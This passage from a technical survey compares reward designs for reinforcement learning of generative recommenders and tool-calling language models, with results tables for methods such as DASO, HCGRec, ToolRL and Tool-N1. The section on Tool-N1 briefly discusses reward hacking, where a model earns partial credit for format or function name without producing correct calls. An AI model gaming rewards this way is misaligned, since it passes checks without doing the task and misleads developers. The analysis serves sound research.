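where *m* is the number of correct codes before the first mistake. R_rank, which comes from MiniOneRec, is a small penalty on wrong items. It applies only when the group contains the right item, and is larger for wrong items that the policy ranked higher.

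GRPO doesn't update the supplied codes, because the policy didn't choose them. Completions therefore teach the policy how to continue along the right branch, but not how to enter it. In the example, all 16 responses now begin with the right first code, so the six original rollouts that got nothing else right score below average, and GRPO makes all their codes less likely, including the correct first one. DASO's loss also has a supervised term that counters this by raising the probability of the recorded ID on every prompt. Yu and colleagues added it to keep the policy from forgetting items it could already predict.

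The DASO experiments used two sizes of Qwen2.5 model on Amazon's Industrial and Office categories. The table gives Recall@5, and each of the last three rows is for a version of DASO with one part changed.

| Training | Industrial, 1.5B | Industrial, 3B | Office, 1.5B | Office, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.1035 | 0.1123 | 0.1231 | 0.1217 |
| MiniOneRec's GRPO | 0.1321 | 0.1334 | 0.1420 | 0.1313 |
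| GRPO with the target added to groups | 0.1345 | 0.1342 | 0.1421 | 0.1456 |
| Sibling-GRPO | 0.1361 | 0.1321 | 0.1500 | 0.1483 |
| DASO | 0.1421 | 0.1476 | 0.1639 | 0.1683 |
| DASO without credit for correct beginnings | 0.138 | 0.143 | 0.155 | 0.158 |
| DASO with fixed difficulty labels | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.154 | 0.151 |
| DASO without the supervised term | 0.139 | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.159 |

Removing credit for correct beginnings reduced DASO's gain over MiniOneRec's GRPO by 28 to 41 percent, and the rest of the gain did not depend on partial credit. All these figures come from single runs, and in the smaller Industrial model the effect of the credit was about 19 of 4,533 customers. The number of completions also matters. The smaller Office model scored 0.156 when the maximum was changed from 9 to 5, and 0.159 when it was changed to 13.

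DASO helped mainly where the supervised model had failed. With the smaller Office model, DASO put the right item in its top five for roughly 105 more customers than GRPO did. It gained about 90 customers for whom all the supervised model's candidates had the wrong first code, and about 45 for whom some candidate had the right first code but none was the right item. It lost about 30 customers for whom the supervised model had already found the item.

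On an internal Meta dataset with four-code IDs and about 226,000 items, the top 20 recommendations included the right first code for 54.2 percent of prompts, compared with 47.2 percent under GRPO. They included the right item for 4.67 percent of prompts, compared with 4.23 percent under GRPO, so most of the improvement in finding the right first code didn't lead to finding the right item.

### Giving part of the answer as a hint

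*Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCGRec, a method that determines how much help each prompt needs before reinforcement learning begins. It first generates 16 candidates from the supervised model without help. If the target isn't among them, it tries again with the first of the target's four codes as a hint, then the first two, then the first three. It keeps the shortest hint that gets the target into the candidates and uses it throughout training. The recommender gets no hints at test time.

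HCGRec uses the item-code tree but gives no partial credit. It applies GRPO only to the codes that the policy generated, with an all-or-nothing reward for the complete ID. For the hinted codes, it uses a supervised loss with a weight of 0.005, which trains the policy to produce them from the customer's history alone.

The tests used a 3-billion-parameter model on three Amazon categories with 6,250 to 13,839 items each. Hints reduced the share of groups with no training signal at the end of training from 55 to 12 percent in Arts and from 63 to 17 percent in Instruments.

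| Category | Measure | Supervised | GRPO, exact match | Hints only | Full HCGRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | Recall@10 | 0.1094 | 0.1179 | 0.1189 | 0.1180 |
| Instruments | Recall@50 | 0.1844 | 0.1681 | 0.1941 | 0.1985 |
| Arts | Recall@10 | 0.1164 | 0.1215 | 0.1248 | 0.1257 |
| Arts | Recall@50 | 0.1941 | 0.1906 | 0.2007 | 0.2006 |
| Games | Recall@10 | 0.0804 | 0.0825 | 0.0857 | 0.0857 |
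| Games | Recall@50 | 0.1998 | 0.1815 | 0.1972 | 0.2012 |

The benefit near the top of the list was small compared with the number of groups recovered, and Recall@10 hardly changed in Instruments. This is possibly because a hinted group mostly trains the policy to finish an ID whose beginning is already right, whereas at test time the policy has to generate the beginning too. The supervised loss on hinted codes improved Recall@50 in Instruments and Games but not in Arts, and raising its weight to 0.1 made results worse.

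The two papers report different results on whether to adjust the help as the policy improves. DASO did better with fresh rollouts than with labels assigned before training. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that recalculating hints during training did worse on most measures than keeping them fixed. However, DASO's fixed version applies the same recipe to every hard prompt, while HCGRec's finds the shortest sufficient hint for each one.

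When a group of rollouts contains no right answer, *ReCast* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rollout furthest from the target with the target itself. It starts from OpenOneRec, an open recommender in which 85 percent of groups still contained no right answer after 20,000 training steps. Training then makes the target more likely and the closest wrong answer less likely, and ignores the rest of the group. Matching codes determine which wrong answer is closest, but don't enter the reward. Across five tasks, the share of prompts with a correct first answer rose by 9 to 37 percent relative to ordinary GRPO, though from low levels, such as 2.30 to 2.52 percent for products. Making the inserted answer more likely amounts to imitation, because the policy never sampled it.

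### Learned value estimates on the same tree

DASO and HCGRec use the target to direct their rollouts. *Spend Search Where It Pays* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes V-STAR, which instead learns to predict which branches are promising. A small network attached to the policy estimates the expected reward from each partial ID. The network learns to rate partial IDs that match the target as good. It learns to rate others lower the less the items sampled on that branch resemble the target, as measured by embeddings of the items' descriptions.

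V-STAR uses this estimate to choose training candidates. It starts with a narrow *beam search*, which keeps only the most probable beginnings at each level. It then uses a fixed amount of computation on beginnings where the estimate is high and the policy's prediction of the next code is uncertain. This can recover items on branches that the beam search dropped. The reward still depends on the finished ID, so a bad estimate can't make a wrong item count as right, though it can waste search.

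Using the value estimate as well as the policy's uncertainty to guide the search raised Recall@10 slightly, from 0.1604 to 0.1641 in Industrial and from 0.1688 to 0.1746 in Office. For this gain, developers have to train another network, embed every item's description and tune the search. V-STAR can use ordinary beam search after training, so serving need not take more computation. In a five-day test on 5 percent of WeChat Channels traffic, the value of sales from advertising recommendations was 1.23 percent higher with V-STAR than with beam search and GRPO.

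V-STAR's other component, Sibling-GRPO, needs no learned estimate. It compares only branches that split from the same point and scores each one by the average reward of its rollouts. Suppose the group contains the target, (94, 93, 57), along with (94, 93, 171), (94, 12, 40), (94, 30, 8) and (15, 103, 53), and only the target receives a reward.

| Choice | Average reward of each branch | Advantages |
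|---|---|---|
| First code | 94: 1/4; 15: 0 | +1; −1 |
| Second code, after 94 | 93: 1/2; 12: 0; 30: 0 | +1.41; −0.71; −0.71 |
| Third code, after 94 and 93 | 57: 1; 171: 0 | +1; −1 |

The near miss (94, 93, 171) gets positive credit for its first two codes and negative credit only for the third, even though the reward was all-or-nothing. A code on a wrong branch can't get credit just because it happens to match the target's code at that level. But if no rollout produces the right item, every average is zero and the comparison produces no update.

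With the same candidates, replacing GRPO with Sibling-GRPO raised Recall@10 from 0.1598 to 0.1640 on Industrial and from 0.1712 to 0.1749 on Office. DASO's comparison with Sibling-GRPO is less clear because, for the smaller model, Yu and colleagues list the same six scores that Jiang and colleagues published for the complete V-STAR system. Those scores probably include the effect of the value-guided search and may come from a different starting model.

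Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Semantic RL*, use a value estimate because their task has no reference item. Their policy makes recommendations throughout a session, and the reward comes from clicks, so no rule can determine which code was right. They train a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward, to give one value before the first code and another after each code. Learned weights combine these into a single value V(s) for the user's current state *s*. With reward *r*, next state *s′* and discount factor γ, the advantage is

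$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Wang and colleagues describe this as credit assignment at the level of codes, but the formula computes one advantage for the whole recommendation and applies it to every code. The separate values can improve the baseline, but they don't distinguish good codes from bad ones within an ID.

In simulated sessions from the RL4RS dataset, which has 283 items, the full system's total reward was 12.31, compared with 10.73 without the multi-level critic and 10.06 for the best competing method. The critic has to learn from sparse clicks while the policy is changing, and its errors affect every update. In a seven-day advertising test, the full system's conversion rate was 18.4 percent higher than a supervised system's, but this comparison doesn't isolate the critic's contribution.

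*PROMISE* (2026) also uses a learned estimate when serving recommendations. A process reward model scores each partial item code as the recommender generates it. Combined with a wider search, this let a smaller recommender outperform larger ones.

### Better ranking, worse retrieval

Most of these tests cover only the top five or ten items, although the systems may produce far more. *OneSearch-V2* (2026), a shopping search system, gives each code its own advantage and scales the update by whether the codes before it are correct. It searches for 512 candidates, but Chen and colleagues point out that its developers compared versions with and without reinforcement learning on only the first ten.

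Chen and colleagues, who found that GRPO can make a long list of recommendations worse, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with MiniOneRec's version of GRPO. The recorded purchase earns 1, and matching only some of its codes earns no credit. If the purchase is among the 16 candidates, the other 15 receive penalties, which are larger for higher-ranked candidates. Otherwise, every candidate earns 0.

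They rank the full catalog and use NDCG@10 to measure accuracy at the top of the ranking and Recall@K, with K in the hundreds, to measure retrieval. The table shows changes from the supervised model in percentage points, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows results with their proposed remedy, *out-of-rollout anchoring*.

| Dataset | Items | NDCG@10 | Recall@10 | Recall@100 | Recall@500 | Recall@500 with anchoring |
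|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 3,459 | +0.95 | +0.44 | −2.77 | −5.14 | −0.70 |
| Industrial | 3,686 | +0.43 | +0.51 | −1.27 | −1.51 | +0.40 |
| Beauty | 12,101 | +0.38 | +0.47 | −0.31 | −0.49 | +0.23 |
| Toys | 11,924 | +0.40 | +0.50 | −0.40 | −0.04 | +0.42 |
| Sports | 18,357 | +0.01 | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.67 | +0.23 |

Retrieval got worse on every dataset, but the decline was large only on Office. There, the median rank of purchases that the supervised model had ranked 2 to 10 improved from 4 to 3, while the median for those it had ranked 11 to 50 worsened from 26 to 44.

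The objective doesn't require this loss of recall. Chen and colleagues prove that a policy that exactly maximized expected hits, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the supervised model, would have at least the supervised model's expected recall at every list length. In practice, training uses one purchase per history, updates only the sampled candidates and shares one network across all customers. The penalties on plausible items, which caused the loss, therefore add up over many prompts and carry over to similar customers who would buy those items. If such an item is missing from those customers' rollouts, training on their own prompts doesn't restore its probability.

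They tested this explanation by adding up, before reinforcement learning, the advantages each item would receive from the supervised model's candidates. For Office customers whose next purchase was among the items with the most negative totals, Recall@500 fell by 23.4 points after reinforcement learning without anchoring and by 3.1 points with it.

Anchoring adds one term to the loss. For each prompt, it samples 16 items outside the rollouts. Half share their first two codes with a candidate and the other half share the first code, so the tree determines which items to protect. The loss is

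$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + 0.1\,\text{KL}(q_0 \parallel q_\theta)$$

where q₀ and q_θ are the probabilities that the supervised model and the policy assign to these 16 items, rescaled to add up to 1. The KL term measures how much the two distributions differ. GRPO can still move probability from all these items to the top candidates, but pays a penalty for changing their relative probabilities. NDCG@10 didn't differ significantly from plain GRPO in any run.

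Chen and colleagues didn't test giving credit for correct beginnings of item codes, so their finding applies only to the standard exact-match reward with its rank penalty. DASO's evaluation covers only the top 20, so, like SAPO's, it would not detect a loss further down the list.

There is some evidence that hints help. In all three of HCGRec's categories, exact-match GRPO reduced Recall@50 below the supervised model's level, while full HCGRec ended above it. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation, since with hints, training on a prompt can raise its target's probability even when unaided rollouts miss the target. In Arts and Games, though, the supervised method of Rajput and colleagues had the highest Recall@50, at 0.2076 and 0.2118.

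*ReCast*'s update may be riskier because it always penalizes the closest wrong answer. Chen and colleagues tried a similar contrast with direct preference optimization, a method that makes one answer more likely relative to another. Recall@500 in Office fell by 4.1 points when the rejected item came from the supervised model's top candidates, but didn't fall when rejected items were chosen at random. *ReCast* reports better recall than ordinary GRPO among 32 outputs, but that list is too short to reveal such a loss.

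## Tool calls: credit for parts or only for the whole call

Zheng and colleagues suggested that a tool-call schema could supply rewards the way a tree of item codes does, but they didn't test it. Tool calls suit the idea better in one respect, because a request for Friday's weather in Oslo usually has one right call, whereas a customer's next purchase depends partly on chance.

Two experiments gave conflicting results on how to reward such calls. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) got better results by crediting each correct part, while *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) did better by rewarding only completely correct calls.

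### The parts of a call

A tool is a function that a program offers to the model, such as a weather service or a calculator. The prompt gives each tool's name, its purpose and a schema of its parameters. To use a tool, the model writes a call, usually in JSON, a text format for named fields:

```
{"name": "get_weather", "parameters": {"city": "Oslo", "date": "Friday"}}
```

This call has a tool name (get_weather), two argument names (city and date) and two argument values (Oslo and Friday). A program reads the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model.

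Unlike item codes, arguments can come in any order, so a checker looks up each one by name and compares its value with the one in the reference call. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the most widely used benchmark for tool calls, does something similar by parsing calls into syntax trees. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that this lets BFCL accept different argument orders and formatting while still rejecting values of the wrong type.

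Some requests need several calls at once, so the checker has to decide which predicted call to compare with which reference call. Other requests need no call, because no available tool fits or the user has left out necessary information. The model should then answer in words or ask a question.

### ToolRL's reward

ToolRL scores a set of predicted calls P against a set of reference calls G in three ways. The first term compares the tool names, N_P and N_G, by dividing the number of names in both sets by the number in either:

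$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|}$$

The other two terms compare each reference call *g* with the predicted call *p* that the checker has paired with it. One measures the overlap of argument names in the same way, and the other counts the reference arguments that have exactly the right value:

$$r_{\text{param}} = \sum_{g \in G} \frac{|\text{keys}(g) \cap \text{keys}(p)|}{|\text{keys}(g) \cup \text{keys}(p)|}, \qquad r_{\text{value}} = \sum_{g \in G}\ \sum_{k \in \text{keys}(g)} \mathbf{1}[g_k = p_k]$$

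The checker chooses the pairing with the highest total, R_max. The highest possible total, S_max, is 1 for the tool names, plus 1 for each reference call, plus 1 for each reference argument. ToolRL then rescales the result to run from −3 to 3:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

A response earns one more point if its reasoning, calls and reply appear between the required markers and in the required order. The full reward therefore ranges from −3 to 4.

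For the Oslo request, S_max is 4. The table applies the formulas to several possible responses, leaving out the format point.

| Response | Tool name | Argument names | Values | R_correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right call | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right call with an extra argument, "units" | 1 | 2/3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Saturday instead of Friday | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| "location" instead of "city" | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 |
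| Tide service instead of weather service, same arguments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| No call | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Under these formulas, calling the wrong service with the right city and day earns as much as calling the right service with the wrong day, a flaw that *MATCH* (2026) calls credit leakage. The formulas also don't penalize repeating a correct call, because the set of tool names stays the same and the checker leaves the extra call unpaired.

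ToolRL adds all the scores into one reward, so training can still make a wrong date more likely when the city next to it is correct. The experiments test whether a denser reward helps, but not Zheng and colleagues' further idea of giving each part its own advantage.

### What coarser rewards cost

Qian and colleagues trained on 4,000 examples. Half came from ToolACE, which includes requests best answered without a tool. A quarter came from Hammer, which hides tool and argument names so that the model has to read the descriptions. The other quarter came from xLAM, where a request may need several calls. They split longer conversations into single steps, each with its own reference. During training, they sampled four rollouts per prompt and did not penalize the model for drifting from the starting model.

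With the full reward, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 41.97 to 58.38 percent on BFCL. Imitation training on the same 4,000 examples instead lowered its score to 36.53 percent.

To find out how much the partial credit contributed, Qian and colleagues trained three smaller models with progressively coarser rewards. They kept the format point in every version.

- The *original* reward uses the formulas above.
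- The *fine-grained* reward still counts correct values one by one, but gives no credit for a partial overlap of tool names or argument names.
- The *intermediate* reward credits a call's arguments only if all the names and values are right.
- The *coarse* reward gives credit only if the entire set of calls is right.

In the table, "single-turn calls" is accuracy on BFCL's curated test calls, and "no suitable tool" is the share of cases in which the model correctly avoided calling a tool that didn't fit.

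| Model | Reward | Overall | Single-turn calls | No suitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Original | 46.20 | 77.96 | 56.44 |
| | Fine-grained | 40.71 | 78.00 | 24.84 |
| | Intermediate | 37.65 | 77.94 | 12.45 |
| | Coarse | 36.72 | 76.44 | 12.24 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Original | 52.98 | 81.58 | 84.85 |
| | Fine-grained | 52.06 | 81.65 | 78.14 |
| | Intermediate | 51.36 | 81.15 | 75.74 |
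| | Coarse | 51.40 | 79.48 | 77.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 44.10 | 74.38 | 62.23 |
| | Fine-grained | 39.82 | 64.71 | 56.68 |
| | Intermediate | 38.62 | 59.83 | 55.68 |
| | Coarse | 35.95 | 52.00 | 61.92 |

Every model had its best overall score with the original reward, but coarser rewards weakened different abilities in different models. With the coarse reward, the smallest Qwen model wrote calls almost as accurately as with the original one, but it lost the ability to recognize that no tool applied. The overall score also includes BFCL's "Live" section, which consists of real users' requests, and the model's accuracy there fell from 60.73 to 41.27. *ToolSample* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 882 of the 2,251 Live requests have no suitable tool, so a fall of 44 points on such requests would account for about 17 of the 19 points lost. The Llama model's calls, by contrast,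 became much less accurate, while its ability to refrain from calling hardly changed.

It isn't obvious why partial credit would teach a model when not to call a tool. When a request needs a tool, the original reward scores a nearly correct call much higher than no call, while the coarse reward scores both as failures. If anything, partial credit should therefore encourage calling. Qian and colleagues don't discuss why the small Qwen model became so much more likely to call tools when trained without it.

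This ability may vary a lot between training runs. Qian and colleagues also tried changing the weight of correctness relative to the format point, while still crediting every part. One variant gave correctness a range of −1 to 1, another switched weights partway through training, and a third shifted them gradually. Once all the rollouts in a group have the right format, rescaling correctness by a fixed factor doesn't change GRPO's advantages. The format reward rose sharply within the first 30 of a little over 100 training steps, so these variants should differ from the original mainly at the start, yet their results varied widely.

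| Model and measure | Original | Smaller range | Abrupt switch | Gradual shift | Coarse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, no suitable tool | 56.44 | 16.44 | 10.61 | 57.20 | 12.24 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, no suitable tool | 84.85 | 78.07 | 76.42 | 88.82 | 77.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, single-turn calls | 74.38 | 67.77 | 65.54 | 83.00 | 52.00 |

For both Qwen models, two of the variants with full partial credit did about as badly as the coarse reward. The early weighting may have lasting effects, or the scores may differ this much by chance. We can't tell which from one result per setting, so the Qwen losses are weak evidence about partial credit. The Llama result is stronger evidence because its score of 52.00 is well below every score that reweighting produced.

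### Tool-N1's all-or-nothing reward

Zhang and colleagues trained Tool-N1 with a simpler rule. A response earns 1 if its reasoning and its call are between the right markers and the call has the same tool name and arguments as the reference call. Otherwise it earns 0.

They compared this rule with two versions that gave partial credit. One gave 0.2 for the right reasoning format even if the call was wrong. The other gave that 0.2 plus another 0.2 for the right function name. A fourth version kept the binary reward but didn't require the reasoning format. All four used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the table gives accuracy on BFCL's single-turn calls.

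| Reward | Curated requests | Live requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 89.25 | 80.38 | 84.82 |
| 0.2 for format | 87.83 | 79.64 | 83.74 |
| 0.2 for format and 0.2 for function name | 88.54 | 76.61 | 82.58 |
| Binary, no reasoning format required | 87.63 | 76.24 | 81.94 |

Each kind of partial credit lowered the average by about one point. The clearest drop was on Live requests, where adding both kinds lowered the score by 3.77 points, or about 51 of the 1,351 test calls. Format credit alone lowered it by about 10 calls, a difference small enough to be chance. Dropping the reasoning format lowered the average more than either kind of partial credit did.

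Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of the binary reward to less reward hacking. They suggest that with partial credit, the model may fit superficial features such as the format or the function name without getting the whole call right. They didn't measure this, and report only benchmark accuracy. Evidence of hacking would be a rising share of rollouts that receive the partial credit of 0.2 or 0.4 while the share of fully correct calls stalls or falls. Shang and colleagues found that partial credit can also slow learning without reward hacking.

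Tool-N1's partial credit also covered only the easier parts of the task. Feng and colleagues found that models trained with ToolRL's reward usually learned tool names and argument names together, while values were much harder to learn. Tool-N1's partial reward doesn't distinguish between calls with different mistakes in their values. A request to the weather service for the right city on the wrong day earns 0.4, and so does one with both values wrong. ToolRL's reward differs by 1.5 points between these two cases.

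### Why the two results are hard to compare

The experiments differ in several other ways.

| | ToolRL's comparison | Tool-N1's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that earn credit | tool names, argument names, each value | reasoning format, tool name |
| Strictest reward | exact match, plus a separate format point | exact match and format together |
| Models | Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B, Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
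| Training examples | 4,000 from ToolACE, Hammer and xLAM | about 70,000 from xLAM and ToolACE |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | none | small |
| Benchmark | BFCL V3, including longer conversations and requests with no suitable tool | single-turn calls from BFCL as of April 2025 |

ToolRL and Tool-N1 also differ in their coarsest and finest rewards. ToolRL's coarse version still gives separate credit for format, so its closest counterpart is Tool-N1's version with 0.2 for format, not the binary reward. Tool-N1's ablation includes no separate credit for argument names or values. Both findings could therefore be right, since credit for values might help while credit for format and function names might do slight harm.

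The two studies also disagree less than their benchmark results suggest. Tool-N1's comparison left out requests with no suitable tool, where the smallest ToolRL model lost most of its points. Both studies measured curated single-turn calls, and on those the original ToolRL reward beat the coarse reward by only 1.5 points for the smaller Qwen model and 2.1 for the larger.

The starting model may also matter, because partial credit is most useful when all the rollouts for a prompt fail, which happens less often with a capable model. Before training, Qian and colleagues' models got 16 percent (Qwen 1.5B), 17 percent (Llama 3B), 43 percent (Qwen 3B) and 66 percent (Qwen 7B) of BFCL's curated calls right. If they succeeded equally often on the training prompts, all four rollouts would fail in about 50, 46, 11 and 1 percent of groups. The overall losses from the coarse reward follow the same order,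 at 9.5 points for Qwen 1.5B, 8.2 for Llama 3B and 1.6 for Qwen 3B. Qian and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison on Qwen 7B, the size that Zhang and colleagues used. This explanation also fits Llama 3B better than Qwen 1.5B, whose calls stayed accurate under the coarse reward.

Feng and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They tested both methods on the same 7B Qwen2.5 model and averaged five runs.

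| Measure | Before training | Tool-N1 | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL V3 overall | 47.68 | 53.91 | 56.96 |
| Curated single-turn calls | 68.98 | 77.50 | 85.21 |
| Live requests | 63.31 | 73.39 | 73.39 |
| Longer conversations | 8.88 | 10.00 | 13.25 |
| No suitable tool | 71.93 | 77.85 | 75.87 |
| API-Bank, a second benchmark | 58.29 | 60.47 | 61.81 |

ToolRL did better overall, mainly on curated calls. It had no advantage on Live requests, where Zhang and colleagues had found the greatest harm from partial credit, and it was slightly worse at refraining from calls. This comparison is the best evidence that ToolRL's detailed reward works at the 7B size. However, it compares two complete methods rather than just their rewards, and Feng and colleagues say little about how they trained the Tool-N1 baseline. Their baseline scored 77.50 on curated calls, against 89.25 in Zhang and colleagues'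 own experiments. That gap is larger than the difference between the two methods here, so training details other than the reward evidently matter a great deal.

### Exact and approximate values

Both methods compare argument values exactly. That works for numbers and fixed options, but a search query or the text of a message can have many acceptable wordings. Ni, Pu and colleagues (2026) object in *STAR* that all-or-nothing rewards penalize these alternatives. ToolRL's reward has the same problem to a lesser degree, because a reworded value earns no credit but the other parts of the call still can.

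Their remedy, designed for very small models, gives each text value a score for similarity. The score, ROUGE-L, depends on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Numbers still have to match exactly. If *p* is a predicted call, *g* is its reference and *s* is the similarity of two values, the call's score is

$$\text{sim}(p,g) = \frac{\sum_{k \in \text{keys}(p) \cap \text{keys}(g)} s(p_k, g_k)}{|\text{keys}(p) \cup \text{keys}(g)|}$$

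The reward is the sum of these scores divided by a number that grows with the number of predicted calls, so unnecessary calls lower it. Any format error makes the reward −1.

Ni and colleagues started from a 0.6-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to imitate a larger one and scored 47.59 on BFCL. Further training with ToolRL's reward left the score at 47.35, while the similarity reward raised it to 50.41. The gap was wider on single-turn curated tasks, where the model scored 64.81 with ToolRL's reward and 76.27 with the similarity reward. Their method also filters out groups with uniform rewards, as *DAPO* does, so the similarity reward may not explain the whole difference.

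Scoring by similarity also introduces errors. If the reference city is "Oslo", the answer "Oslo, Norway" scores only 0.67, although a weather service would probably treat them alike. The answer "9 May" scores 0.5 against the reference date "8 May", even though the forecast would be for the wrong day. Word overlap doesn't distinguish harmless variations from mistakes, so the policy gets substantial credit for some calls that would give the user the wrong result.

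*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trains models on multi-step tasks and counts a required step as completed if a call has the right function name and argument names. A model could earn all of that credit with entirely wrong argument values, so the method adds a separate bonus for the share of values that match.

### Rewarding only the format

Another experiment suggests that some of the benefit of a tool-call reward may come from teaching the model to write calls that a program can read. In *MCP Bridge*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to use tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside software. Their full reward has one part for choosing the right tools and another for writing valid JSON between the right markers, and they also trained with each part alone.

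They tested the models on 300 requests and scored the choice of tools by F1, which penalizes missing and unnecessary tools. They tried four training algorithms, including GRPO, and compared the best result for each reward. Picking the best of four noisy results can exaggerate a score, so the table also gives the average of the four.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Full reward | Tool choice only | Format only |
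|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Best of four | 62.7 | 67.4 | 61.3 | 67.1 |
| | Average of four | | 65.1 | 59.3 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | Best of four | 71.6 | 73.4 | 68.6 | 73.4 |
| | Average of four | | 72.0 | 67.8 | 71.6 |

Format reward alone came within half a point of the full reward in every row, although it uses no reference answer and doesn't depend on which tool the model picks. Before training, 21.7 percent of the 4B model's responses contained no readable call, more than twice the share that named a wrong tool. A model that can often choose the right tool but fails to write a readable call can improve just by learning the format. Only 12.3 percent of the 8B model's responses contained no readable call, and on average that model gained nothing from the format reward.

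Rewarding only the choice of tool left both models below their starting scores, and Ahmadi and colleagues don't establish why. This reward should also encourage readable calls, since a response without one can't match the reference. The 95 percent confidence intervals extend about five points on either side of each score, so the small differences between the full and format-only rewards mean little.

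The test also didn't check argument values, so a call to the weather service with the wrong city and date would count as fully correct. The result therefore shows that format can account for most of the improvement in choosing tools, but not that a format reward can teach a model to fill in the arguments correctly.

### Larger models and a stronger baseline

These comparisons of rewards used models with at most 8 billion parameters, but the online retailer Shopee has applied ToolRL's formula to a much larger one. *Each Prompt Matters* (Shopee LLM Team, 2025) describes using the formula unchanged as the tool-use reward for CompassMax-V3-Thinking, which has hundreds of billions of parameters. The model was more accurate than Shopee's earlier CompassMax-V3 on Live calls (79.57 percent versus 73.20) and longer conversations (19.50 versus 12.00), but less accurate on curated calls (83.73 versus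 86.46).

These changes can't be credited to the formula, because the new model also learned from another model's reasoning and trained on mathematics, programming and shopping tasks, some of them scored by a learned reward model. The case shows the reward is practical at that scale, but Shopee didn't compare it with a binary reward.

Imitation is an alternative to training with partial credit, and it needs the same reference calls but less computation. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) compares the two on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three collections of tool calls. Its GRPO reward weights format at 0.2, tool names at 0.3 and arguments at 0.5, with partial credit for arguments. For imitation, it uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

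When the test requests came from the same collection as the training examples, imitation was best in 15 of 18 settings and GRPO in 2. When they came from a different collection, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 settings and imitation in 19, but GRPO's average lead over imitation was less than one point. Qian and colleagues found a much larger lead on BFCL. The type of imitation may explain part of the difference. In a check on the 4B model, Laskar and colleagues found that LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 3.5 to 7.6 points.

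Their results also show that partial credit doesn't guarantee stable training. After GRPO on ToolACE, the 4B model's accuracy on xLAM requests fell from 76.6 to 41.4 percent, and the 32B model's fell from 78.3 to 57.0. The 8B and 14B models, trained the same way, improved slightly. In ToolACE, 56 percent of the training examples need no tool, whereas every xLAM request needs one. The losses could therefore come from policies that had learned to call tools too rarely. Qian and colleagues' smallest model, by contrast, called tools too often under the coarse reward.

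## Combining the parts of a tool-call score

A developer who scores the parts of a call separately must still combine the scores into one reward, and the rule for combining them determines which mistakes earn the same reward. Suppose a user asks for a flight from Oslo to Paris on 8 May. The reference answer is a call to a flight-booking tool with three arguments, "from", "to" and "date". The table shows the scores for four possible outputs under four rules, excluding points for format.

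| Output | All or nothing | Sum | Gate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: train-booking tool, all three values right | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B: flight tool, one value wrong | 0 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| C: flight tool, all three values wrong | 0 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| D: right call | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The sum is ToolRL's published formula. A and B each earn four of the five possible points, which ToolRL rescales to 1.8. The gate comes from *MATCH* and the product from *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026).

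### Gating arguments on the tool name

A *gated reward* credits a part only if the parts it depends on are correct. The recommendation rewards that stop counting at the first wrong code are gated. *MATCH* gates tool-call rewards too, on the grounds that a correct argument means nothing if the tool is wrong.

That is too strong for this example, because "from", "to" and "date" mean the same for trains as for flights. Output A therefore shows that the policy interpreted most of the request correctly. But with a single advantage for the whole response, reinforcing A also makes the policy more likely to call the train tool. With other tools, a match can also be a coincidence, as when "id" identifies a customer in one tool and an order in another.

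ToolRL may not reward wrong tools as much as its formula implies. Feng and colleagues describe it as checking argument names "on the premise that the tool name is correct". With that condition, A would earn −3, the minimum, and the leak would disappear from this example. ToolRL's own paper prints the formula without the condition, as does *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (2026), which still uses the additive formula. We can't tell from the formula alone which version ToolRL's experiments used.

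MATCH's score for a predicted call is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the tool name is wrong} \\ 0.4 + 0.3\,\mathbf{1}[\text{all argument names match}] + 0.3\,\mathbf{1}[\text{all names and values match}] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When a request needs several calls, MATCH averages the scores over the reference calls. It also adds a small reward or penalty for format.

Besides having a gate, this rule differs from ToolRL's in that it doesn't credit values one by one, so output C, which has every value wrong, earns the same 0.7 as B. A gated rule can still credit each value separately. *HiDiffTIR* (2026), a method for tasks with several rounds of tool use, keeps ToolRL's separate counts and multiplies their normalized total by 1 if the tool name is right and 0 if it is wrong. A then earns 0, C earns 0.4 and B earns 0.8.

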